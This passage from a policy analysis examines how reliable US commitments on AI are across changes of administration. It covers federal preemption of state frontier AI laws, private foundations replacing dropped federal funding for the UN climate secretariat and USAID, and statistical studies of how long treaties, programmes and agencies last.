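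The draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas the frontier laws cover. In return, it would create federal duties that go further than California's or New York's.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
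|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not passed |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, meeting federal minimum standards |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Power to stop a model | No | No | Yes, by renewable emergency order |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
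| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

A hostile administration could weaken the FRONTIER Act without repealing it. The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary to run the system. That official could raise the size thresholds to exempt more companies, or delay licensing the outside reviewers on whom the largest developers' assessments depend. A court might find that new thresholds had ignored the bill's instruction to cover developers that pose catastrophic risks, but a lawsuit would take time. Meanwhile, the bill would prevent states from making up for weaker federal oversight with their own laws.

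On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that largely fixes this problem with *floor preemption*, in which a federal law overrides weaker state rules but lets states keep or pass stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The incoming Democratic majorities make it unlikely that Congress will pass a broad ban on state laws before January 2029, but they are too small to override a veto of Trahan's version. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

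### The case for one national rule

Each state legislature can define an AI system differently. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, told the same panel that conflicting rules cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of certain states. His group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

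The complaint about small businesses does not apply well to the frontier laws, because their main duties apply only to companies earning more than $500 million a year. Better arguments for a national rule are that it would cover developers in every state and that federal officials can use classified intelligence that state regulators never see. A foreign partner also needs a promise from the whole country, because otherwise a company could build a forbidden system in the state with the loosest rules.

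A national law may also last longer if both parties help write it. Obernolte and Trahan argued in June that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). If Trahan now proceeds alone, she may get a stricter bill, but one that a Republican Congress would be more eager to repeal. Floor preemption is still the safest design for a pledge that must survive a hostile president, because companies would still have to follow state rules if federal officials stopped enforcing the national ones.

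### What state laws can reach

Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, which makes them easy for the state to regulate. A state can also influence companies based elsewhere by restricting what they sell within its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. A state could likewise forbid the sale of services from any AI model that had not passed agreed safety tests. If California did this, a developer in Texas would have to comply or give up 39 million potential customers. The ban would not stop that developer from training a model in Texas and using it only inside its own business.

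States can't regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress allows it, so they can do almost nothing to preserve a restraint pledge that covers military AI. They can't license exports either, so a governor couldn't restore chip sales to a partner country if Washington barred them. State attorneys general can police companies, as those of California and Delaware do under their conditions on OpenAI, but they can't make promises to foreign governments on the country's behalf.

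| | Climate Alliance | Outbreak network | State frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can undo it | Each governor | Each state's governor or health department | Each state's legislature and governor, or Congress for all states at once |
| By what act | An announcement | Leaving, or no longer taking part | Repeal, weak enforcement, or federal preemption |
| How fast | A day | A day | Usually months |
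| Main cost | Criticism from voters who care about climate | The loss of early warnings | A public vote against AI safety rules |
| Who could sue | Almost nobody | Almost nobody | The state, over federal interference, but hardly anyone over the state's own repeal |

Having more states involved protects a partner against the results of state elections, but not against a president who has the support of Congress. As an invented example, suppose that California, New York and Illinois each have a 90% chance of keeping their frontier AI laws through the next presidential term, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all three drop them is only one in a thousand. But if there is also a 20% chance that Congress preempts all the laws together, the chance that at least one survives is about 80%, compared with 72% if California had acted alone.

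States could also prepare for a president abandoning a pledge by passing *trigger laws*, with strict testing duties that take effect only if federal testing stops. Companies would have less to gain from lobbying Washington to drop the pledge, because the state duties would replace the federal ones. The trigger should be the absence of a federal testing requirement, not the president's withdrawal from an agreement. A law that responds directly to a diplomatic decision would look much more like the state foreign policy that the Supreme Court has struck down.

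## Foundations paying for commitments that Washington dropped

Private donors have replaced some of the federal money that the states could not replace. When Donald Trump stopped paying the UN climate secretariat in January 2025, the foundation of the billionaire Michael Bloomberg offered within days to cover the missing dues. Bloomberg has given about two-thirds of what the United States owes. After Trump began closing the foreign aid agency USAID that year, donors raised at least $125 million in emergency money for programmes it had dropped. That was less than half of 1% of what Washington cut.

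### Bloomberg and the UN climate secretariat

The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) runs the annual climate summits and supports reviews of countries' climate reports. Member governments pay for its core budget on an agreed scale, and anyone can give to a separate supplementary fund. The United States typically provides 22% of the core budget, according to Climate Home News' *After Trump's pullback, Bloomberg promises to fill US funding gap*.

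Bloomberg first promised to cover a shortfall in June 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Barack Obama's administration had committed $15 million for 2018 and 2019. The United States paid $2.5 million in 2018, and Bloomberg Philanthropies expected it to pay the same in 2019, which left a gap of $10 million. Bloomberg covered the gap with $4.5 million in 2018 and $5.5 million in 2019.

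The secretariat recorded his $10 million in its supplementary fund, not in the core budget that the United States had underpaid, and in November 2019 the United States still owed that budget €7.9 million, as UNFCCC's *Status of contributions as at 15 November 2019* (2019) shows. In 2020 the Trump administration paid €7.0 million towards its old debts but nothing towards that year's dues, according to UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 31 December 2020* (2021), so it was paying late but had not stopped altogether.

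Bloomberg's contribution in 2020 is less clear. His foundation says it helped fill the gap that year too, and The Hill's *Bloomberg charity to cover UN funds revoked with Paris Agreement withdrawal* puts the foundation's commitment for 2017 to 2020 at about $15 million. But the secretariat's list of voluntary gifts for 2020 doesn't include Bloomberg.

Joe Biden's administration paid off the last of the debt, just under €3.4 million, in 2024. It also paid that year's dues in full, and Argus Media's *Bloomberg to fund UN climate body in lieu of US* (2025) suggests that officials expected Trump to stop paying. On his first day back, Trump ordered officials to "immediately cease or revoke" any financial commitment under the convention. Three days later, Bloomberg Philanthropies promised in *UN Special Envoy Michael R. Bloomberg Announces Effort to Ensure U.S. Honors* that it and other American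 funders would cover the country's payments and reporting duties.

The money took longer to arrive. The secretariat had recorded no payment from Bloomberg by 30 May 2025 (UNFCCC, 2025). In November its head, Simon Stiell, announced that the foundation would fill the gap in the core budget (Table.Media, *UNFCCC budget*, 2025). UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026) lists a $12.05 million payment from Bloomberg, again to the supplementary fund. By then the United States owed the core budget €15.4 million (about $18 million) for 2025 and 2026. Bloomberg's payment equals roughly two-thirds of that, and any gift he made in the second half of 2025 would raise the share.

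The core budget for 2024 and 2025 was fully funded anyway, because the secretariat could draw on unspent balances and interest (UNFCCC, 2026). This year is harder, because at the end of June governments still owed more than half of their dues for 2026, and China owed almost as much as the United States (UNFCCC, 2026). A donor who covers one country's share can't also cover everyone else's late payments.

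Bloomberg's promise on reporting has limits too. In 2017 he and Jerry Brown, then California's governor, started a project to add up the climate commitments of states, cities and companies. These totals are informative, but they don't meet the federal government's duty to report.

The United States will owe no new dues after it leaves the convention in February 2027. The remaining members will probably have to pay more or cut the budget, and a promise to cover the American share will no longer correspond to any agreed amount.

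### Emergency money after USAID closed

In early 2025, USAID staff who specialised in finding cost-effective aid began listing cancelled programmes that private donors could save. Some worked on the list outside office hours and others after losing their jobs. They favoured programmes that did a lot of good per dollar, such as treatment for malnourished children, and needed only a fairly small grant to keep going. The effort became known as Project Resource Optimization.

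The list grew to about 80 programmes. By September 2025 donors had funded all of them, giving more than $110 million in total. Other emergency funds raised at least $15 million more.

USAID had cancelled about 5,300 awards, so the list covered roughly 1.5% of them. The agency told Congress in March 2025 that the cancellations would save about $28 billion.

| Federal money | Amount lost | Private replacement | Share replaced |
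|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate secretariat, 2018–2019 | $10 million, as Bloomberg Philanthropies expected | $10 million | 100% |
| UN climate secretariat, 2025–2026 | About $18 million | $12 million | About 67% |
| USAID awards cancelled in 2025 | About $28 billion | At least $125 million | About 0.4% |

The USAID figure is rough, because the government would have spent the $28 billion over several years and foundations also gave money outside the emergency funds. But even if the true loss were $10 billion and private donors had given four times the amount counted, they would have replaced 5% of it.

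The difference is mostly size. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave away $3.7 billion in 2024, and the American dues for 2026 are about $10 million, less than 0.3% of that. The United States provided around $11 billion in climate finance to developing countries in 2024, about three times the foundation's total giving. Climate Home News found no sign in early 2025 that anyone would replace that money. Other governments don't seem to be replacing it either. New public pledges of climate finance fell by more than 70% in 2026 (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*).

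Large programmes are also harder to restart. A secretariat can carry on when a payment comes late, but a clinic that has dismissed its nurses and run out of drugs can't reopen the day a grant arrives.

Other funders may not rescue an international body even if its budget is small. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that the UN's climate science panel is a small body, yet its authors warned of a funding crunch in an open letter. In *Donald Trump's move to quit UN climate treaty risks funding gaps* (Dennehy, 2026), a climate diplomacy specialist expected major gaps at many of the international bodies that Trump abandoned in January 2026, even though states and companies had stepped in before.

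### The case against private rescues

Donors fund the work that interests them. The secretariat's supplementary fund received 60% of the money it needed for 2024 and 2025, and the money was spread very unevenly across projects. A project to promote climate solutions with businesses and other partners got 88% of its €40.7 million budget. Technical reviews of countries' climate reports got 31%, and a project that included legal training for young negotiators got 2%. Governments as well as foundations made these choices, but dues paid to the core budget would have given donors less control over which work was funded.

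Project Resource Optimization at least published the reasoning behind its choices, and its staff knew the programmes. Governments have favourites too, and USAID often spent money where doing so served American foreign policy. A foundation can avoid most of the problem by giving an organisation money without conditions, so that its members decide how to spend it.

More troubling, a rescue may make it easier for a government to walk away. If clinics stay open and summits go ahead, voters see less damage and Congress feels less pressure to restore the money. Other governments may also come to rely on donors. In 2025 the UNFCCC secretariat asked governments for a 24.4% increase in its core budget and got 10%, which left voluntary gifts to make up the difference, as Daily Maverick's *A small UNFCCC budget fight signals a big climate justice crisis* (2025) complained.

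A private gift does more financial harm than good only if it reduces the expected government payment by more than the gift itself. Bloomberg's gift equals 67% of the American debt to the secretariat, so it would have to lower the chance of the United States paying that debt by more than 67 percentage points. That is very unlikely, and the Trump administration paid €7.0 million in 2020 after Bloomberg had already given $10 million. The emergency money for aid replaced only 0.4% of what USAID had cancelled. If that money lowered the chance of Congress restoring the rest by even half a percentage point, the expected loss would exceed the gift.

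Nobody has shown that the emergency money had that effect. It also funded some of the most cost-effective programmes available, so each dollar probably did more good than the average dollar of lost aid. The children it fed could not have waited for Congress to change its mind. Donors to large programmes should still publicise how little of the lost aid they are covering.

Private money also depends on very few donors. Bloomberg, who is 84, and the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, together gave 76% of what the supplementary fund received between January and mid-May 2026. By the end of August their share had fallen to 49% because more governments had paid, according to UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). Government funding is concentrated too, with the United States and China responsible for 42% of the new core budget, ThePrint reports. But a government's dues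 are an international obligation that a later administration may pay off, as Biden's did. A donor can drop an unsigned pledge in a day with little consequence beyond embarrassment, and the intended recipient usually can't sue.

### What foundations have promised for AI

The OpenAI Foundation made the largest promise. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health research and protection against AI risks. Two months later it announced grants to 208 American nonprofits totaling $40.5 million, equal to 0.16% of that sum. It hasn't promised any of this money to a particular foreign government.

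Other promises are smaller and more international. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, began at the 2025 Paris summit with pledges of $400 million and hopes to reach $2.5 billion within five years. The funders have published much more about what they intend to give than about what they have paid.

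Private donors generally can't replace a large federal programme, but AI may become an exception. If the OpenAI Foundation gave away 5% of its roughly $130 billion stake each year, it would spend $6.5 billion, more than six times the hypothetical $1 billion yearly pledge to a partner country. But nearly all of this wealth is in OpenAI shares. If a hostile administration punished OpenAI as it punished Anthropic, the shares might lose value just when the partner needed the money.

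Some AI promises also need permission or obedience, which a foundation can't buy.

| Promise | What a foundation could pay for | What only Washington can provide |
|---|---|---|
| AI training for developing countries | All of it, at the scale of the $100 million American pledge of 2024 | Nothing essential |
| Joint safety inspections | Inspectors, equipment and a secretariat | Access to government sites, and a law that opens private ones |
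| Chips for a partner | The purchase price | An export licence, where one applies |
| Access to American models | The subscription | Freedom from export bans like that of June 2026 |
| Restraint in military AI | Research and public monitoring | The restraint itself |

A foreign partner could ask foundations to guarantee the running costs of an AI agreement, such as its inspectors' salaries. Accepting a private guarantee for a promise of chips would be unwise, because the money could not buy them if the Commerce Department refused an export licence.

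### Federal power over foundations

An administration that has dropped a commitment may also retaliate against the foundations that fund it. American foundations depend on their exemption from income tax, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can revoke. A foundation can challenge the decision in court, and federal law forbids the president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. An investigation can still cost a foundation years of legal fees and frighten its grantees, whatever the outcome.

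Trump's second administration has threatened to use these powers. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to identify possible investigations of diversity programmes at large organisations, including foundations with assets of $500 million or more. That August a senior Justice Department official asked federal prosecutors to plan investigations of the Open Society Foundations, founded by George Soros. In September Trump signed a memorandum directing officials, including the head of the IRS, to pursue anyone who financed political violence. Open Society denied supporting violence.

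None of this was about climate money, but the threats can still reduce it, because a foundation that has to defend itself against prosecutors has less money and attention for other people's commitments. Open Society gave the UN climate secretariat's supplementary fund $3 million in 2024, more than the federal government's $2.74 million, according to UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2024).

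A president with the support of Congress could do more. In May 2025 the House voted to raise the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10% as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed the increase. A foundation with $5 billion in investment income would have owed $500 million a year instead of about $70 million.

A partner can reduce this risk by recruiting donors in several countries, since the IRS has no power over the charitable status of a British trust. The partner should also ask for signed multiyear grants and as much of the money as possible in advance.

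## Statistical studies of which US commitments last

To measure how often commitments end, rather than how a few well-known ones ended, researchers have followed thousands of American agreements, programmes and agencies over several decades. They found that treaties outlast executive agreements, and that programmes and agencies are more likely to end after the other party takes power. The studies are less clear about why some commitments last, and nearly all of their data come from before 2025.

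### How long treaties and executive agreements last

Every year the State Department publishes *Treaties in Force*, a list of the country's binding agreements. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, used it to study 7,966 treaties and executive agreements reported between 1982 and 2012. He used survival analysis to estimate the risk that an agreement listed one year would be missing the next. This method can include agreements still in force in 2012 by counting them as having lasted at least that long.

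Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko allowed for differences in subject, partner country, president and party control of the government. Legal differences don't explain this, since a president can leave either kind of agreement without Congress. Nyarko's explanation is that winning two-thirds of the Senate takes so much political effort that presidents will usually do it only for promises they take seriously. He therefore thinks partners should trust a treaty more.

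Koremenos (2019) objected in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long each agreement was meant to last. An agreement that both sides keep until its planned end date disappears from the list just like one that a president abandons. The United States made four successive agreements with Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s on sales of surplus farm goods, changing the goods and amounts each time. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a failure, although the cooperation continued.

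Koremenos also examined a random sample of international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. The executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as crop prices, and to have a fixed end date. Her objection is serious, but she did not rerun Nyarko's analysis to account for planned end dates. Some of the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements might remain, especially because Nyarko had already controlled for differences in subject.

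Her argument also suggests that the United States could promise a partner equipment of a fixed total value for ten years and renegotiate only the choice of equipment. Nobody knows which chips a partner will need in eight years, and short agreements let both sides adjust. The coffee-exporting countries, for example, renegotiated their quotas several times after 1962, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983. But a hostile president could end a short AI pledge by not renewing it.

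### The selection problem

Even if every ending on Nyarko's list were a broken promise, treaties might last longer only because governments choose them for promises they already intend to keep, an effect statisticians call *selection*.

Suppose that over a decade, successors break 10% of a president's firm promises and 50% of the weak ones. Suppose also that 80% of treaties are firm promises, compared with 30% of executive agreements, and the rest are weak. Successors would then break 18% of the treaties and 38% of the executive agreements, even though turning a weak promise into a treaty would not make them any less likely to break it.

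Nyarko's own explanation relies partly on selection, because he thinks a treaty shows how committed the president is. A partner can therefore learn about a president's commitment from their willingness to go to the Senate. It learns less if it demands a treaty from a reluctant president, but the Senate vote is still a sign of support in both parties.

The Paris Agreement shows how the same cause can determine both the form of a promise and whether it lasts. Barack Obama joined without the Senate because he had little hope of winning 67 votes, and the same Republican opposition made it likely that a Republican president would leave. But support for a treaty can also disappear in the decades after the Senate approves it. Donald Trump also left the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition in 1992.

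Selection also makes the law against leaving NATO hard to judge, because Congress passed it for an alliance that most members already supported.

### Federal programmes after a change in Congress

In 2010, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published a study of all 2,059 federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme was more likely to end or change when a later Congress differed politically from the one that had created it. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes a jump in programmes being ended in Ronald Reagan's first year, when Republicans took the Senate, and another after a conservative majority took office in the 1990s. When the party that had held the majority lost 10% of its seats, spending on programmes fell by about 4%.

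In its first ten years, a programme had a 1% chance each year of ending outright, and a 4–5% chance of either ending or changing. If those risks stayed constant, the chances of getting through one, two or three presidential terms would be as follows:

| What counts as failure | Yearly risk | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme ends | 1% | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| It ends or changes, lower estimate | 4% | 85% | 72% | 61% |
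| It ends or changes, higher estimate | 5% | 81% | 66% | 54% |

If only an outright ending counts as a breach, these chances are far above the 55% that the partner needed in the invented bargain. If any change counts, the chance of lasting 12 years is between 54% and 61%, so the deal might leave the partner slightly better or slightly worse off. Some changes would be harmless or even improvements, so the right figure probably lies between these results.

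These estimates average quiet years with the more dangerous ones after a change of party, so the risk under a hostile majority would be higher than the table shows. Programmes became safer after about ten years, as interest groups and officials built up support for them. An AI programme for a foreign country might never gain that protection, because its recipients would not vote in American elections, although companies that sold them chips might lobby for it.

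### Agencies, and protecting them from the president

An early study found that only 27 of 421 government agencies had closed, which seemed to confirm the common claim that agencies live forever. But the study looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so it missed any that opened and closed between those dates.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tracked all 426 agencies that were created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the US government's official manual. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had closed. His article gives the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure. Lewis compared agencies year by year and found that they were more likely to be closed when their political opponents took over Congress or the White House.

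The 59% figure overstates how often the government abandons a commitment, because it usually moves a closed agency's work elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining work. But Lewis's method would also miss most commitments abandoned by hollowing out an agency, because it counts an agency as alive if it formally exists, even with no money and hardly any staff.

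Age may protect agencies less reliably than it seemed to protect programmes. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, by Daniel Carpenter and Lewis, argues that politicians close an agency only after they have learned enough about it to want it closed. The risk of closure could therefore rise for some years before it falls, and an AI fund that survived its first hostile president might still be in danger under the second.

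Congress can shield an agency from the president by giving its leaders fixed terms, requiring members from both parties or exempting its budget from White House review. A later study of the same period, Lewis's *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), found that agencies with such protections lasted longer. A new majority can repeal the protections, but Lewis argues that they reduce the president's influence over an agency, so its policies stay closer to what Congress wants and Congress has less reason to close it.

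This finding may be another case of selection, because Congress may have shielded the agencies it already valued most. It is also less reassuring than it was in 2004, because one of the main protections in Lewis's study may no longer work for many agencies since the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Lewis also cites research on countries with two-party parliaments, where a new majority can repeal a law easily. Politicians there try to protect a policy by delivering its benefits early and spreading them among many groups. A US president with a supportive Congress has similar power, so the same tactics would suit an AI pledge that might face such a president.

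### New leaders, alliances and international bodies

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel tested whether military alliances between 1919 and 1989 were in more danger when a new leader relied on different groups for support. Such a leader, like a president elected by different groups of voters, has more reason to reverse a predecessor's promise. The change made little difference in democracies, but it did put alliances in more danger in other countries.

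This finding is good news for America's partners, but it may not apply well to an AI pledge. The data end in 1989, when both American parties supported the country's main alliances. The result is also an average across democracies, few of which let one person leave an agreement as freely as the United States lets its president. And a government can keep an alliance for years at little extra cost if nobody attacks, while opponents of a yearly payment to a foreign country can try to cut it in every budget.

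Exits from international organisations have been rare too. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. They tested several possible causes and found that countries were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from those of other members or when other countries had already left, and that nationalism was not the main cause.

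Their data stop in 2014, before Trump first took office. A count of exits can also hide how unstable a membership is. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, under Reagan and rejoined under George W. Bush. It left again under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Each departure so far has been temporary, but a partner with a ten-year plan could hardly rely on such a member.

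### How much other countries trust American promises

Whether a partner accepts a bargain depends on how reliable it believes the United States is. In a survey experiment in Britain, published in 2022 as *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy*, Rachel Myrick prompted some respondents to think about the divide between America's parties. They were less willing to enter future partnerships with the United States than respondents who had not seen the prompt, and more sceptical of its leadership. The prompt had less effect on their views of immediate security.

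The experiment is strong evidence that the prompt caused the difference, because the people who saw it were chosen at random. It is weaker evidence about how governments behave, since ministers know far more about American politics than most voters do and won't change their minds after reading a paragraph. Still, Myrick found damage to expectations about the distant future, which is where an AI bargain is most exposed.

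Ordinary opinion polls show how fast trust can fall. In a Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries in early 2025, a median of 34% of people had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. In a European Council on Foreign Relations poll published in January 2026, 16% of people in the EU countries surveyed called the United States an ally. Most of the others did not see it as hostile, and many chose the weaker term "necessary partner".

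These polls can't separate distrust of a president from distrust of the country. Pew's 2021 survey suggests that the two differ. Median confidence in the US president across 12 countries rose from 17% under Trump to 75% under Biden, but only about one in ten people, in a slightly larger group of countries, called the United States a "very reliable" partner. A new president may restore trust in the presidency within months, but a country that is giving up its AI programme needs to trust the United States itself.

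### Whether the older figures still apply

Trump ended foreign commitments in 2025 and 2026 much faster than the older studies would have predicted. USAID cancelled about 5,300 awards, or about 85% of the total, within two months of his inauguration and kept roughly 900. Berry and his colleagues had found that about 1% of young domestic programmes ended in a typical year. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a programme can survive after many of its awards have been cancelled, but that difference can't account for so large a gap.

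The same caution applies to the 66 international bodies that Trump told his agencies to leave in January 2026. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found roughly three withdrawals a year by all countries combined. Many of the 66 would not count in their study, because the list includes UN offices and informal coalitions. Even if only 20 counted, the list would equal about seven years of withdrawals worldwide.

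The older assumption that a law protects an agency also looks weaker. Lewis expected agencies created by statute to be harder to close, because closing them requires Congress to act. Congress established USAID in a 1998 law and never repealed the law, but the administration closed the agency.

The older research was partly right about 2025, when a change of party again triggered terminations. Domestic programmes with many recipients have also generally fared better than foreign aid, as the interest-group account would suggest. The main differences were that the president was willing to end more at once and that the need for legislation did less to slow him.

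A partner can't know whether the next hostile president will behave like Trump in 2025 or like his predecessors. If it considers the two equally likely, averaging the 96% survival rate for programmes over four years and the 15% rate for USAID's awards gives about a 56% chance of survival. That is barely above the 55% the partner needs in the invented bargain, and it covers only one presidential term.
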